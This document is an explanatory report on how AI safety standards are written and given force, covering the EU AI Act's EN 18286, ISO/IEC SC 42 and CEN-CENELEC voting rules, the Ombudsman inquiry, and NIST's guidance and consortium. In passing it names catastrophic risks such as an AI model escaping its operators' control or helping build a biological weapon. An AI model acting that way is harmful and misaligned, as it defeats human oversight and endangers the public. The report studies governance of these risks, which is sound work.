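# What standards bodies can deliver for AI safety: outputs, timelines and enforceability

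## What a standard is and who writes them for AI

AI safety standards are documents that set out how organisations should build, test and manage AI systems to limit the harm those systems do. Technical committees write many of them, and groups of companies and government laboratories write others. Nearly all are voluntary when published, but some become binding later, for instance when a legislature refers to them in a law or a customer writes them into a contract.

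The EU's AI Act shows how a standard is requested, written and given legal effect. In May 2023, while the Act was still being prepared, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two organisations to write standards to support it: CEN, the European Committee for Standardisation, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the deadline as first April 2025 and then August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. They approved their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. For a few months it was an ordinary voluntary standard. Then the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Since 14 October 2026, a date given by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, authorities must presume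 that a company following EN 18286 meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company may still ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

EN 18286 covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for how a provider of AI systems governs its work, documents it and keeps control of a system over its life cycle. It is therefore a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs a process but not for how well the product performs. A hiring tool developed through a well-documented process could still rank candidates badly. The European Commission lists ten topics on which it asked for standards, including risk management, robustness, human oversight and cybersecurity. By late October 2026, only quality management, of the ten, had a finished standard in legal effect.

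### Kinds of document

A standard, in the strict sense, is a document that gives requirements or guidance for common use and that a recognised body, called a standards development organisation (SDO), has agreed under set procedures. SDOs generally work by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity.

The two best-known standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish several types of document under similar-looking numbers. A full international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, can contain requirements that an auditor checks. A technical specification can also contain requirements, but ISO and IEC use it when the technology is still changing or when members cannot yet agree on a full standard. A technical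 report may survey methods or describe a problem, but it contains no requirements, so a company cannot claim to conform to it.

A document's grade matters a good deal for safety. In 2020, ISO and IEC's joint AI committee began a project on functional safety and AI, including how to use AI inside a safety function and how to guard AI-controlled equipment with non-AI safety functions. The project led to a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Engineers can use methods from it, but even a company that follows them closely cannot claim to conform to the report. In April 2023, the committee's members agreed to ballot a separate project with "Requirements" in its title (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

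Other documents sit outside this ladder. A guideline offers advice, and any organisation can publish one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that people can compare AI systems on the same footing; a standard may call for a benchmark, but a benchmark alone does not settle what score is good enough. A regulation is law. Public authorities adopt it, and they can punish those who break it. (In the EU the word has a narrower meaning as well: an act, like the AI Act, that applies directly in every member state.)

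Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The maker can do this itself or bring in an outside body. The choice affects how far the result can be trusted, because a company that assesses itself has an interest in passing.

### "Shall" and "should"

Within a standard, the force of each sentence hangs on its verb. ISO, IEC and the European bodies use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. Here is one invented clause written both ways:

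> The provider **shall** test each new version of a model, before release, for its ability to help an untrained person make a pathogen.

> The provider **should** test each new version of a model, before release, for its ability to help an untrained person make a pathogen.

If a company releases a new version without the test, it no longer conforms to the standard under the "shall" clause, and an auditor who finds the gap has to record a failure. Under the "should" clause, the company can skip the test and still truthfully claim to conform, though a careful auditor may ask for its reasons. Drafters who cannot agree on a requirement can often reach agreement by changing "shall" to "should".

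"Shall" binds only those who claim to follow the standard or who must follow it under a law or contract. A strict clause in a standard that nobody has to use may therefore change less than a mild one in a standard that every large customer demands. A "shall" clause can also require very little. "The provider shall consider testing" is formally a requirement, but a company can meet it with minutes showing that it discussed testing at a meeting.

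### Formal standards bodies

The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). ISO and IEC created it in 2017, and it first met in April 2018. Its members are national standards bodies. The American National Standards Institute represents the United States and also runs the secretariat. People from other national bodies, including those of China, Japan, Ireland and Canada, have led its working groups. AI companies have no seat, so their engineers take part as experts through a national body. International organisations can follow and contribute to the work as non-voting liaisons. ISO lists 26 of these, including the European Commission, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, plus another three that take part only in working groups.

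JTC 21 is the European counterpart and is responsible for EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021. Experts from industry, universities and civil society join by applying to their national standards body. European Commission officials attend its meetings as counsellors, but the Commission stresses that they do no drafting.

JTC 21 can adopt an international standard in full, and the Commission prefers international standards where they fit. But the Commission asked for a separate European standard, EN 18286, because in its view the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 differ from those of the quality management system that the AI Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore does not give a company the legal presumption that comes with EN 18286.

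Three other formal bodies matter for AI, and they differ mainly in who can join. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in the United States, lets both individual engineers and companies take part. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) also has companies as members, and is one of three bodies, with CEN and CENELEC, that the Commission can ask for standards to support EU law. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency of member states that also admits companies and universities. Its standards are called "Recommendations" and are not legally binding.

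### Consortia

A consortium is a group of organisations that writes guidance, benchmarks or specifications under its own rules. The Frontier Model Forum brings together developers of the most capable AI models and publishes reports on managing severe risks. MLCommons, an association of companies and academics, builds benchmarks, including some for safety. The Coalition for Secure AI works on the security of AI systems.

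Consortia can choose their members and skip the national delegations, which should make them quicker than SC 42. But outsiders have less reason to regard the result as fair, particularly when the companies whose conduct is at issue write the standard. Consortia can still contribute to the formal bodies' work. MLCommons, for example, is one of SC 42's liaisons and can bring its methods there.

### Government institutes

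The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, issues few AI standards in the strict sense. It publishes voluntary guidance and does measurement work. It also convenes an AI Consortium, which had more than 290 member organisations in March 2026, according to a briefing NIST gave its advisers (NIST, 2026). NIST also described there a pilot project of "zero drafts", in which its staff write a first text with public comment and then offer it to a standards development organisation (SDO), which can turn it into a standard.

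NIST's centre for testing advanced AI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre tests models for abilities that could aid cyber, chemical or biological attacks, and agreements with leading developers give it access to models before release.

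The last change of name was part of a wider one. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US federal agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order's definition, which refers to the existing definition of AI in US law, and finds both terms in use on agency websites. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that legal definitions have not changed for now. So NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a CAISSI draft, is about AI in general, not superintelligence in the older sense of a hypothetical intellect far beyond the human. The same is true of the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", which NIST (2026) released in draft that December as the successor to its AI Risk Management Framework.

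Several other governments have institutes like CAISI. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, the EU and six others launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network runs joint tests and compares methods, but it has no power to bind its members or anyone else.

| Body | Members | Main output | Legal status at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | National standards bodies | International standards, technical specifications, technical reports | Voluntary |
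| JTC 21 (CEN and CENELEC) | National standards bodies in Europe | European standards | Voluntary; a presumption of conformity may follow |
| IEEE | Individual engineers and companies | Standards, recommended practices, guides | Voluntary |
| ETSI | Companies, public bodies, universities | European standards, technical specifications, reports | Voluntary; a presumption of conformity may follow |
| ITU | States, with companies and universities | Recommendations | Voluntary |
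| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of the most capable models | Reports and guidance | None |
| MLCommons | Companies and academics | Benchmarks | None |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Mostly technology companies | Security guidance | None |
| NIST, including CAISSI | A US government agency, advised by a consortium | Guidance, test methods, evaluations | Voluntary |
| International network of AI institutes | Government institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | None |

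### The AI Act's two halves

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. It places its detailed safety requirements on high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, others because they have a sensitive use such as hiring, policing or running critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the standards were late, and postponed these requirements to December 2027 for the sensitive uses and August 2028 for the regulated products. General-purpose models are the large models behind chatbots and agents, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers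 of the most advanced models must also act on risks that include cyberattack and loss of human control, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. The Commission has enforced these duties since August 2026, but by that October it had not requested any standards on them. It points providers instead to a voluntary code of practice, and following the code brings no presumption of conformity.

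The split roughly matches an older distinction between ordinary product safety and catastrophic risk. Product safety deals with known products in known uses, and with harms that happen often enough to count. US regulators crash cars with dummies inside into walls, measure the damage and use the results to set national standards, and a carmaker can recall a model that proves dangerous. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm from which a society might not recover, for example if an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its operators' control. There is no long record of such accidents from which to derive a safe threshold, the danger depends more on what a model can do than on its intended use, and a recall may come too late. The match with the Act is imperfect, since the failure of a high-risk system in a power grid could also kill many people. But all ten topics on which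 the Commission has requested standards concern high-risk systems, so the European process for giving voluntary standards legal effect does not yet cover the models that people most fear could cause a catastrophe.

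## How a formal committee drafts and adopts a standard

An AI standard from ISO and IEC starts as a proposal and, if it gets through the earlier stages, ends with a vote of national standards bodies. The 21st edition of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for all ISO and IEC committees, sets out the steps in between. It took effect on 5 October 2026, the date given in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), and replaced separate supplements for ISO, IEC and their joint committee on information technology. AI standards published before then followed the older rules.

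National bodies join a committee at one of two levels. Participating members, or P-members, do the work and decide most questions. Observers, or O-members, receive the drafts and can comment on them.

### From proposal to published standard

At a meeting in Seoul in April 2024, SC 42 agreed to ballot a proposal on uncertainty quantification, which means estimating how far to trust an AI system's output. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the proposal came with an outline of the text and an editor from Germany. Such proposals can come from a national body, another committee, the committee's own secretariat or certain liaison organisations. The P-members then vote by correspondence, normally over twelve weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee with 17 or more P-members, at least five of those in favour must also nominate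 experts, which screens out ideas that many countries like but few would work on. A country's no vote counts only if it gives a reason.

Later in 2024, *Overview of LITD 30, Stages of development of standard*, from India's national standards body (BIS), listed the uncertainty project as approved work with a draft in progress. A specification on "lightweight" AI systems also went ahead, after SC 42 had sent it to a second ballot in Seoul over a recorded objection from the United States. The United States runs the committee's secretariat, but it could not stop the project alone.

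Experts in a working group write the first full text, the working draft. P-members nominate these experts, and liaison organisations can send their own. A project leader, who must set aside any national position, runs the drafting. Nobody outside the group votes on the wording at this stage, and the group works on the draft until it reaches consensus. If the experts want to widen the document's scope, two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree.

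The text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft. Members have eight weeks to comment, or up to sixteen if the chair allows it, but they do not vote. The secretariat compiles the comments and proposes discussing them at a meeting, circulating a revised draft, or advancing to the next stage. The committee has to respond to every comment, though it need not accept any. Two P-members who disagree with a plan to recirculate the draft or advance it can force a meeting, and if the meeting ends without agreement, another committee draft follows. This can repeat until the chair finds consensus or the committee gives up. After the project's leaders have consulted the working group, the chair can skip this stage to save time.

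Whether a draft has consensus therefore depends a good deal on the chair's judgement. Under ISO/IEC rules, sustained opposition counts against consensus when it comes from "any important part of the concerned interests", and the committee's leadership decides case by case which interests those are. If the leadership finds sustained opposition, it must try in good faith to resolve the disagreement, but it does not have to succeed. If it decides that the objectors are not an important enough part of the concerned interests, it notes their view in the minutes and continues. The objectors can appeal. When the chair is unsure whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may be enough.

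At the enquiry stage, the head office sends the draft to all national bodies, including those outside SC 42, for a twelve-week vote. A body cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes, and a no vote counts only if it comes with technical comments. The working group goes through the comments, and the chair then chooses the next step. A draft that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, it usually goes to a final vote, though the chair can first send out a revised version for another eight-week vote. A draft that fails can go back for another enquiry vote or for more comment in the committee. The committee can also turn it into a technical specification or cancel it.

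The final draft gets a six-week vote. The text is closed by this point, so the committee keeps any comments from national bodies for the standard's next review. If the draft fails, the committee can resubmit it at this stage or an earlier one, publish it as a technical specification, or drop it. If it passes, ISO and IEC have six weeks to correct errors and publish. A project that has not reached this vote after 36 months lapses automatically, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

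### Counting the votes

For both the enquiry draft and the final draft, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

Suppose 30 members vote, all of them P-members, with 21 for a draft and 9 against. The 70% in favour clears the two-thirds test. But 30% of the votes are negative, so the draft fails. Small shifts change the result:

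| Votes for | Votes against | Votes not counted | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 0 | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| 22 | 8 | 0 | 73% | 27% | Fails |
| 23 | 7 | 0 | 77% | 23% | Passes |
| 21 | 7 | 2 | 75% | 25% | Passes |

When only P-members vote, the limit on negative votes is the stricter test, because meeting it requires at least three-quarters of the votes to be in favour. The requirement for two-thirds support among P-members matters when other national bodies also vote. If P-members split 19 to 11 in favour and another 20 bodies all vote yes, only 22% of the 50 votes are negative, but the draft still fails because only 63% of the P-members support it.

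If two of the nine opponents in the example send no technical comments, the rule excludes their votes and the draft passes with exactly a quarter of the remaining votes against it. A country with few AI specialists may therefore struggle to make its opposition count, because somebody there has to read the draft closely enough to write a technical objection.

### The European route

For the AI Act, the process begins with a request from the Commission, which the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC vote on before work starts. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), each new project then needs at least five national members willing to take part. Once the project begins, the members accept a "standstill", which bars them from publishing national standards that would conflict with the European one. The committee must first check whether an international standard would suffice.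 If none does, it usually drafts its own text, as JTC 21 did for quality management.

The chair decides when the draft has enough consensus to go to public enquiry. If there is doubt, the committee's members can decide by majority, and the committee records any sustained opposition. The enquiry lasts twelve weeks, or sixteen if a member asks in advance. Anyone with an interest can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote on the draft during the same period. The committee must then decide what to do about each comment.

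If the enquiry vote is positive and the committee has accepted no technical changes, it may skip the Formal Vote and publish. Otherwise, its secretariat prepares a final text for the Formal Vote, which lasts eight weeks. After a negative enquiry, the committee can revise the draft and either go on to the Formal Vote or hold a second enquiry. If the second enquiry shows that consensus can't be reached, the committee must abandon the project or consider publishing the text as a lesser document. After a successful Formal Vote, the text can change only to remove obvious errors or, in exceptional cases and with a technical board's approval, to prevent a defective standard.

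National standards bodies can choose whether to adopt an ISO standard, but members of CEN and CENELEC must normally publish an approved European standard as their own within about six months and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. This usually applies even to members that voted against the standard. A standard for the AI Act must also pass the Commission's assessment before it can have legal effect.

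At CEN, a draft needs the support of at least 55% of the members voting, and the countries in favour must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. With the same split of 21 to 9, the 70% in favour meets the first requirement. If the 30 countries have 500 million inhabitants and the nine opponents are small countries with 50 million of them, the supporters represent 90% of the population and the draft passes, although it would have failed at ISO. If the nine include several of the largest countries and have 200 million people, the supporters represent only 60% and the draft fails. CENELEC instead requires a simple majority of members and 71% of a weighted vote.

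Votes on drafts that the Commission has requested are counted twice, once across all members and once across only the "Blue-type" members, chiefly the national bodies of EU countries. A draft that passes only among the Blue-type members is still adopted. If it passes only in the count of all members, the technical board discusses it, and if there is no consensus, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote.

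### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the AI Act standards had missed the Commission's deadlines. In a Substack post, Smith attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. At their meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for these standards. The aim was to have them available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

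The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of experts already active in the committee. The group was to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then pass them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also decided that a standard could be published after a positive enquiry, without a Formal Vote. JTC 21 would address comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was out.

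Both steps save time by taking decisions away from people who would otherwise share in them. A working group ordinarily argues over a text until it agrees, but here it receives one that is nearly finished. The ordinary rules also let a committee skip the Formal Vote only if it has considered every comment and accepted no technical changes. Under the October decision, a consumer group could point out a serious flaw during the enquiry and still find it in the published standard. Companies might then rely on that standard, with legal effect, until it is revised. A national body that finds such a flaw has only one strong option, voting against the whole draft, because comments submitted with a yes vote cannot improve the first version.

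That is a loss of consensus, at least as ISO, IEC and the European bodies understand the word. Their shared definition requires both a lack of opposition at the end and a process that tries to take everyone's views into account.

CEN-CENELEC defends the measures as exceptional and temporary, and says the boards consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental interests. It also points out that the enquiry stays open to all. This last argument is weak, because being able to comment matters less when comments cannot change the text. The case for speed is better, because without a harmonised standard companies have to show compliance another way, which Smith describes as more complex and costly. A flawed standard could be better than none, but only if JTC 21 revises it soon.

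### Who takes part

Many of the experts who write the texts work for companies. In India, BIS forms the country's positions through a mirror committee, a national group that follows SC 42's work. In 2024, BIS listed which Indian experts were working on which drafts. Seven were contributing to a specification on checking that AI systems work as intended, and five of them worked for companies: two for Tata Consultancy Services and one each for Intel, Samsung and Lytx. India had proposed the project, and the Intel employee was its editor.

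Other drafts had no active Indian expert. Three people had volunteered to work on the guidance on human oversight, but BIS had no further news of them, and a fourth had not yet joined the committee. The draft requirements on functional safety were in a similar position. India could still comment and vote on both drafts, but experts from other countries were writing them.

An ISO or IEC committee must treat comments from its liaisons, which include consumer and trade union organisations, the same way as comments from national bodies. EU law gives four stakeholder organisations a special role, and the European Commission describes their part in JTC 21 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer association ANEC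 has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work. Other groups are also active, including 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online.

A Commission evaluation published in June 2025 found that EU money offsets most of these four organisations' costs. On average, the EU gives Small Business Standards €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, ECOS €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000. The total of about €4.2 million covers standards work in every field, so only part of it goes to AI. The organisations still named the length of the process and the cost of participation among their main difficulties. A charity without such a grant has to fund the staff time for years of meetings itself.

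The share of JTC 21's experts who come from industry is hard to establish because the committee's online platform shows each expert's appointing national body but not their employer. The best available figure comes from a questionnaire that the inclusiveness task group launched in March 2025. According to the European Commission, it showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts.

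That figure may make the committee look more independent than it is. The Commission gives neither the number of replies nor the size of each group, and a consultant with industry clients could well tick "independent". A head count is also a poor measure of influence. An engineer whose employer lets her spend two days a week on a draft will probably shape more of it than a volunteer who joins the monthly call.

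### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, believes a few large technology companies dominate the committee. In July 2025 it complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was letting private bodies write rules with legal effect behind closed doors. It relied on EU court judgments that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working papers public, and secure a better balance of interests. These proposals were similar to the rules the Commission already has for the expert groups that advise it on new laws.

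The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and put 13 questions to the Commission. She asked how closely it monitors the drafting and how it would review the results. She also asked how many members of JTC 21 represent industry, and what the Commission thought of the argument that the public interest requires the members' names and work to be public.

The Commission answered in February 2026 that seven of its officials followed JTC 21 without a vote, and that its officials observe, advise and review but do not draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards for the Act and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission maintained that the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content, and that it has no power to interfere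 with that content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements.

The Commission has more influence over drafting than its formal role suggests, because it can refuse to give a standard legal effect. When one of its officials tells a working group that a draft falls short of the Act, the experts have a strong reason to rewrite it.

The Commission conceded little on openness. It argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law before a standard has legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also defended industry's central role on the grounds that companies have the technical knowledge and will be the standards' main users. It said that applying the expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules would exclude providers of AI systems from the committee. This is a fair objection to those rules, but not to the request to publish experts'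 affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The Commission responded to that request only by saying that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

In a letter of 30 April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026), Anjinho accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work. But she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies. She noted that the EU's highest court had favoured public access to finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

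The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow. The decision does not by itself make minutes public or disclose participants' employers.

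### How consensus shapes the text

The need for broad agreement is likely to turn numerical limits in a draft into procedural requirements. Suppose a working group wants to limit unequal treatment by hiring tools, and somebody proposes this clause: "The rate at which the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants shall not differ between men and women by more than two percentage points." Every company whose tool misses the limit has a reason to object, and so does any expert who thinks two points is too generous. The editor then offers another version: "The provider shall set, justify and document a limit on this difference." The companies can accept that, and the strict expert may consider it better than nothing. The drafters could also move the two-point figure into a note, which in an ISO/IEC or European standard may explain a requirement but cannot contain one.

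A committee can also settle for a technical specification instead of a full standard. CEN-CENELEC lists lack of support and doubt about consensus among the reasons for doing so.

The work of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 on evaluating language systems partly fits the pattern. In April 2024 the committee clarified the scope of a planned standard, ISO/IEC 23282, which was to define evaluation methods and set requirements for applying the metrics and for the technical resources involved. The scope includes no minimum score, so a developer could test a poor system exactly as the standard requires and report a poor result. But the committee adopted the new scope unanimously, and the resolution mentions no argument over a pass mark, so the case does not show that a dispute removed a threshold. A simpler explanation for the lack of a minimum score is that no single score could suit every kind of language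 system, from one that sorts emails to one that translates medical records.

At the same meeting, SC 42 split its functional safety project into three documents, for requirements, guidance and examples, with almost the same list of topics in each. Drafters could use this split to put an awkward point in the guidance and keep it out of the requirements. The committee gave no reason beyond a recommendation from the working group, so this too is only suggestive. EN 18286 deals with process throughout, but it is a poor test because the AI Act itself requires a quality management system.

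A committee can also end up with the same wording through lack of knowledge as through compromise. The Commission has asked for standards in areas where, as Smith observes, there is no state of the art. If nobody knows what error rate is safe, a requirement to choose a limit and justify it may be the most that experts can honestly write.

In Europe, drafters who settle a disagreement by replacing a limit with a procedure risk failing the European Commission's review of harmonised standards. Under the Commission's checklist, tests should be reproducible, wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. SC 42's experts do not face this review when they write purely international standards.

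The best test would be to follow one disputed clause through its drafts, with the comments on each. An outsider can compare the public enquiry draft with the published standard, but most of the bargaining happens earlier. Under CEN-CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies.

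## How consortia and government institutes write guidance

NIST and industry consortia can publish guidance on AI without an equivalent of ISO's enquiry vote, in which national standards bodies vote on a draft. NIST staff collect comments from outsiders, often over several rounds, but they write the text themselves and the agency decides when it is finished. Consortia work in much the same way, except that their members make the decisions.

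### From mandate to final text

Congress passed a law requiring NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems. It gave the agency two years from 1 January 2021 to do so with other public and private organisations, and required periodic updates. Under the law, the framework must define terms such as safety, fairness and bias, include case studies, and align with international standards where appropriate. It may not require anyone to use a particular product.

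In July 2021 NIST published a request for information, a public notice that invites anyone to send in views before drafting starts, with a deadline of 19 August (NIST, 2021). That October it summarised the replies and held a workshop, and in December it issued a concept paper. NIST then wrote a first full draft, took written comments and discussed the text at a second workshop in March 2022. It did the same with a second draft in October. According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), the final version came out on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks after the two-year deadline.

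NIST calls this process "consensus-driven", but it requires less agreement than ISO's does. Nobody outside the agency votes, and a trade association or campaign group that still objects at the end cannot block publication.

A president can also assign the work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave NIST a list of AI tasks, and by May 2024 NIST (2024) was asking for comments on four drafts written in response. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the agency released four publications in support of the order on 26 July 2024. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The instruction from Congress remained in force because only Congress can repeal it.

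NIST sometimes skips steps or takes them in a different order. For its work on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), it had a request for information and a concept paper open for comment at the same time in early 2026, and planned listening sessions from April (NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The request, on agent security, drew about 400 submissions. For other projects, NIST publishes an "initial public draft", a complete text that it expects to revise. It took comments on such a draft about benchmark tests in early 2026, and its November draft on measuring how much AI helps people with harmful tasks has a 90-day comment period.

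NIST promises to consider the comments it receives but, unlike an ISO committee, doesn't promise to respond to each one. It does make them part of the public record, so an outsider has a better chance of finding out who asked for a change at NIST than at JTC 21.

### The AI Consortium

In November 2023 NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute, and the consortium began work in January 2024. More than 280 organisations joined, and by March 2026 the number had passed 290. Members include nonprofits, state and local governments, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, was a member from the start.

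Each member of NIST's AI Consortium signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, a standard contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation contribute staff, data or equipment to joint research. The laboratory cannot pay its partner. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, foreign organisations can apply but individuals cannot, and NIST screens every applicant. The agreement must name everyone who helps with the work, even briefly.

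The current version of the agreement also restricts what members can say in public about the consortium. They may use one approved paragraph and repost NIST's own announcements. NIST says "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" against members who make them. A member planning an opinion article is supposed to send NIST the draft for clearance. Some of this is sensible, since companies might otherwise advertise their membership as a government endorsement of their products. But the same rule could deter members from saying that they think a task group has done poor work.

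It is hard to attribute any finished document to the consortium, because NIST publishes under its own name and pools members' suggestions with everyone else's. The clearest link is to NIST's zero drafts. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the consortium as one of four sources of input, alongside email, listening sessions and a coordination group. Dunietz leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines and is in a position to know, but the list does not show which passages came from members or whether NIST would have written anything different without them.

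In its March 2026 briefing, NIST said it planned a "re-envisioned" consortium. On 29 May it renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widened its purpose, which NIST (2026) describes as creating a "new measurement science" to promote the development and use of AI. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening before then.

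NIST described the new consortium's six task groups when it announced the change. Two work on testing and on documentation, the subjects of the two zero drafts. Another two work on methods for evaluating AI and assessing its risks. A fifth, run with the US intelligence agencies' research arm, studies weaknesses of language models, such as leaks of sensitive information. The sixth, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium, works on chemical and biological security.

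### What changed with the government

FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* presents the consortium's new name as part of a wider shift in approach under President Trump. Much of that shift comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends more than 90 actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the Risk Management Framework. It also calls for evaluations of Chinese models, including checks on whether their answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

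The AI Safety Institute's successor, CAISSI, now has tasks that would look out of place at a neutral measurement laboratory. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure US "dominance" of international standards. It has published a series of assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

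The new administration has changed NIST's priorities, but much of the work on severe AI risks has so far continued. CAISI still tests models for dangerous abilities, and the November 2026 draft on harmful uses of AI appeared under the same administration that took "safety" out of the centre's name.

Congress's instructions also limit how far a president can redirect the agency. The law still requires the framework to cover fairness and bias, and makes it part of NIST's mission to support standards for detecting bias in training data. NIST can delete a reference to diversity programmes, but dropping bias as a subject would break the law.

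### The zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write first drafts of standards and pass them to standards committees. People it consulted had said that AI standards were needed quickly and that many people with relevant expertise never take part in standards work. It is hard to solve both problems at once because a committee with more people and points of view usually takes longer to agree. NIST aims to gather a wide range of views before the formal process starts, so that the committee receives a thorough text instead of an outline.

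The agency proposed four topics and, after comments, chose two: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing. It kept in reserve the other two, which covered terms for the parts of an AI system and measures against the risks of AI-generated content. For each chosen topic it publishes an outline, takes comments, writes a full draft and revises it. The text then goes to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42.

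NIST's draft on documentation is further along than its draft on testing. NIST published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), in September 2025. The full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), followed in July 2026 and includes templates that a company could fill in for each model or dataset it releases. Comments closed on 16 September, and NIST said the next revision might be the last. On testing, NIST had published only an outline by the end of July 2026, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). NIST plans a general framework without detailed test methods because it considers the field to be changing too fast to standardise them. Neither draft had gone to INCITS/AI by the end of July.

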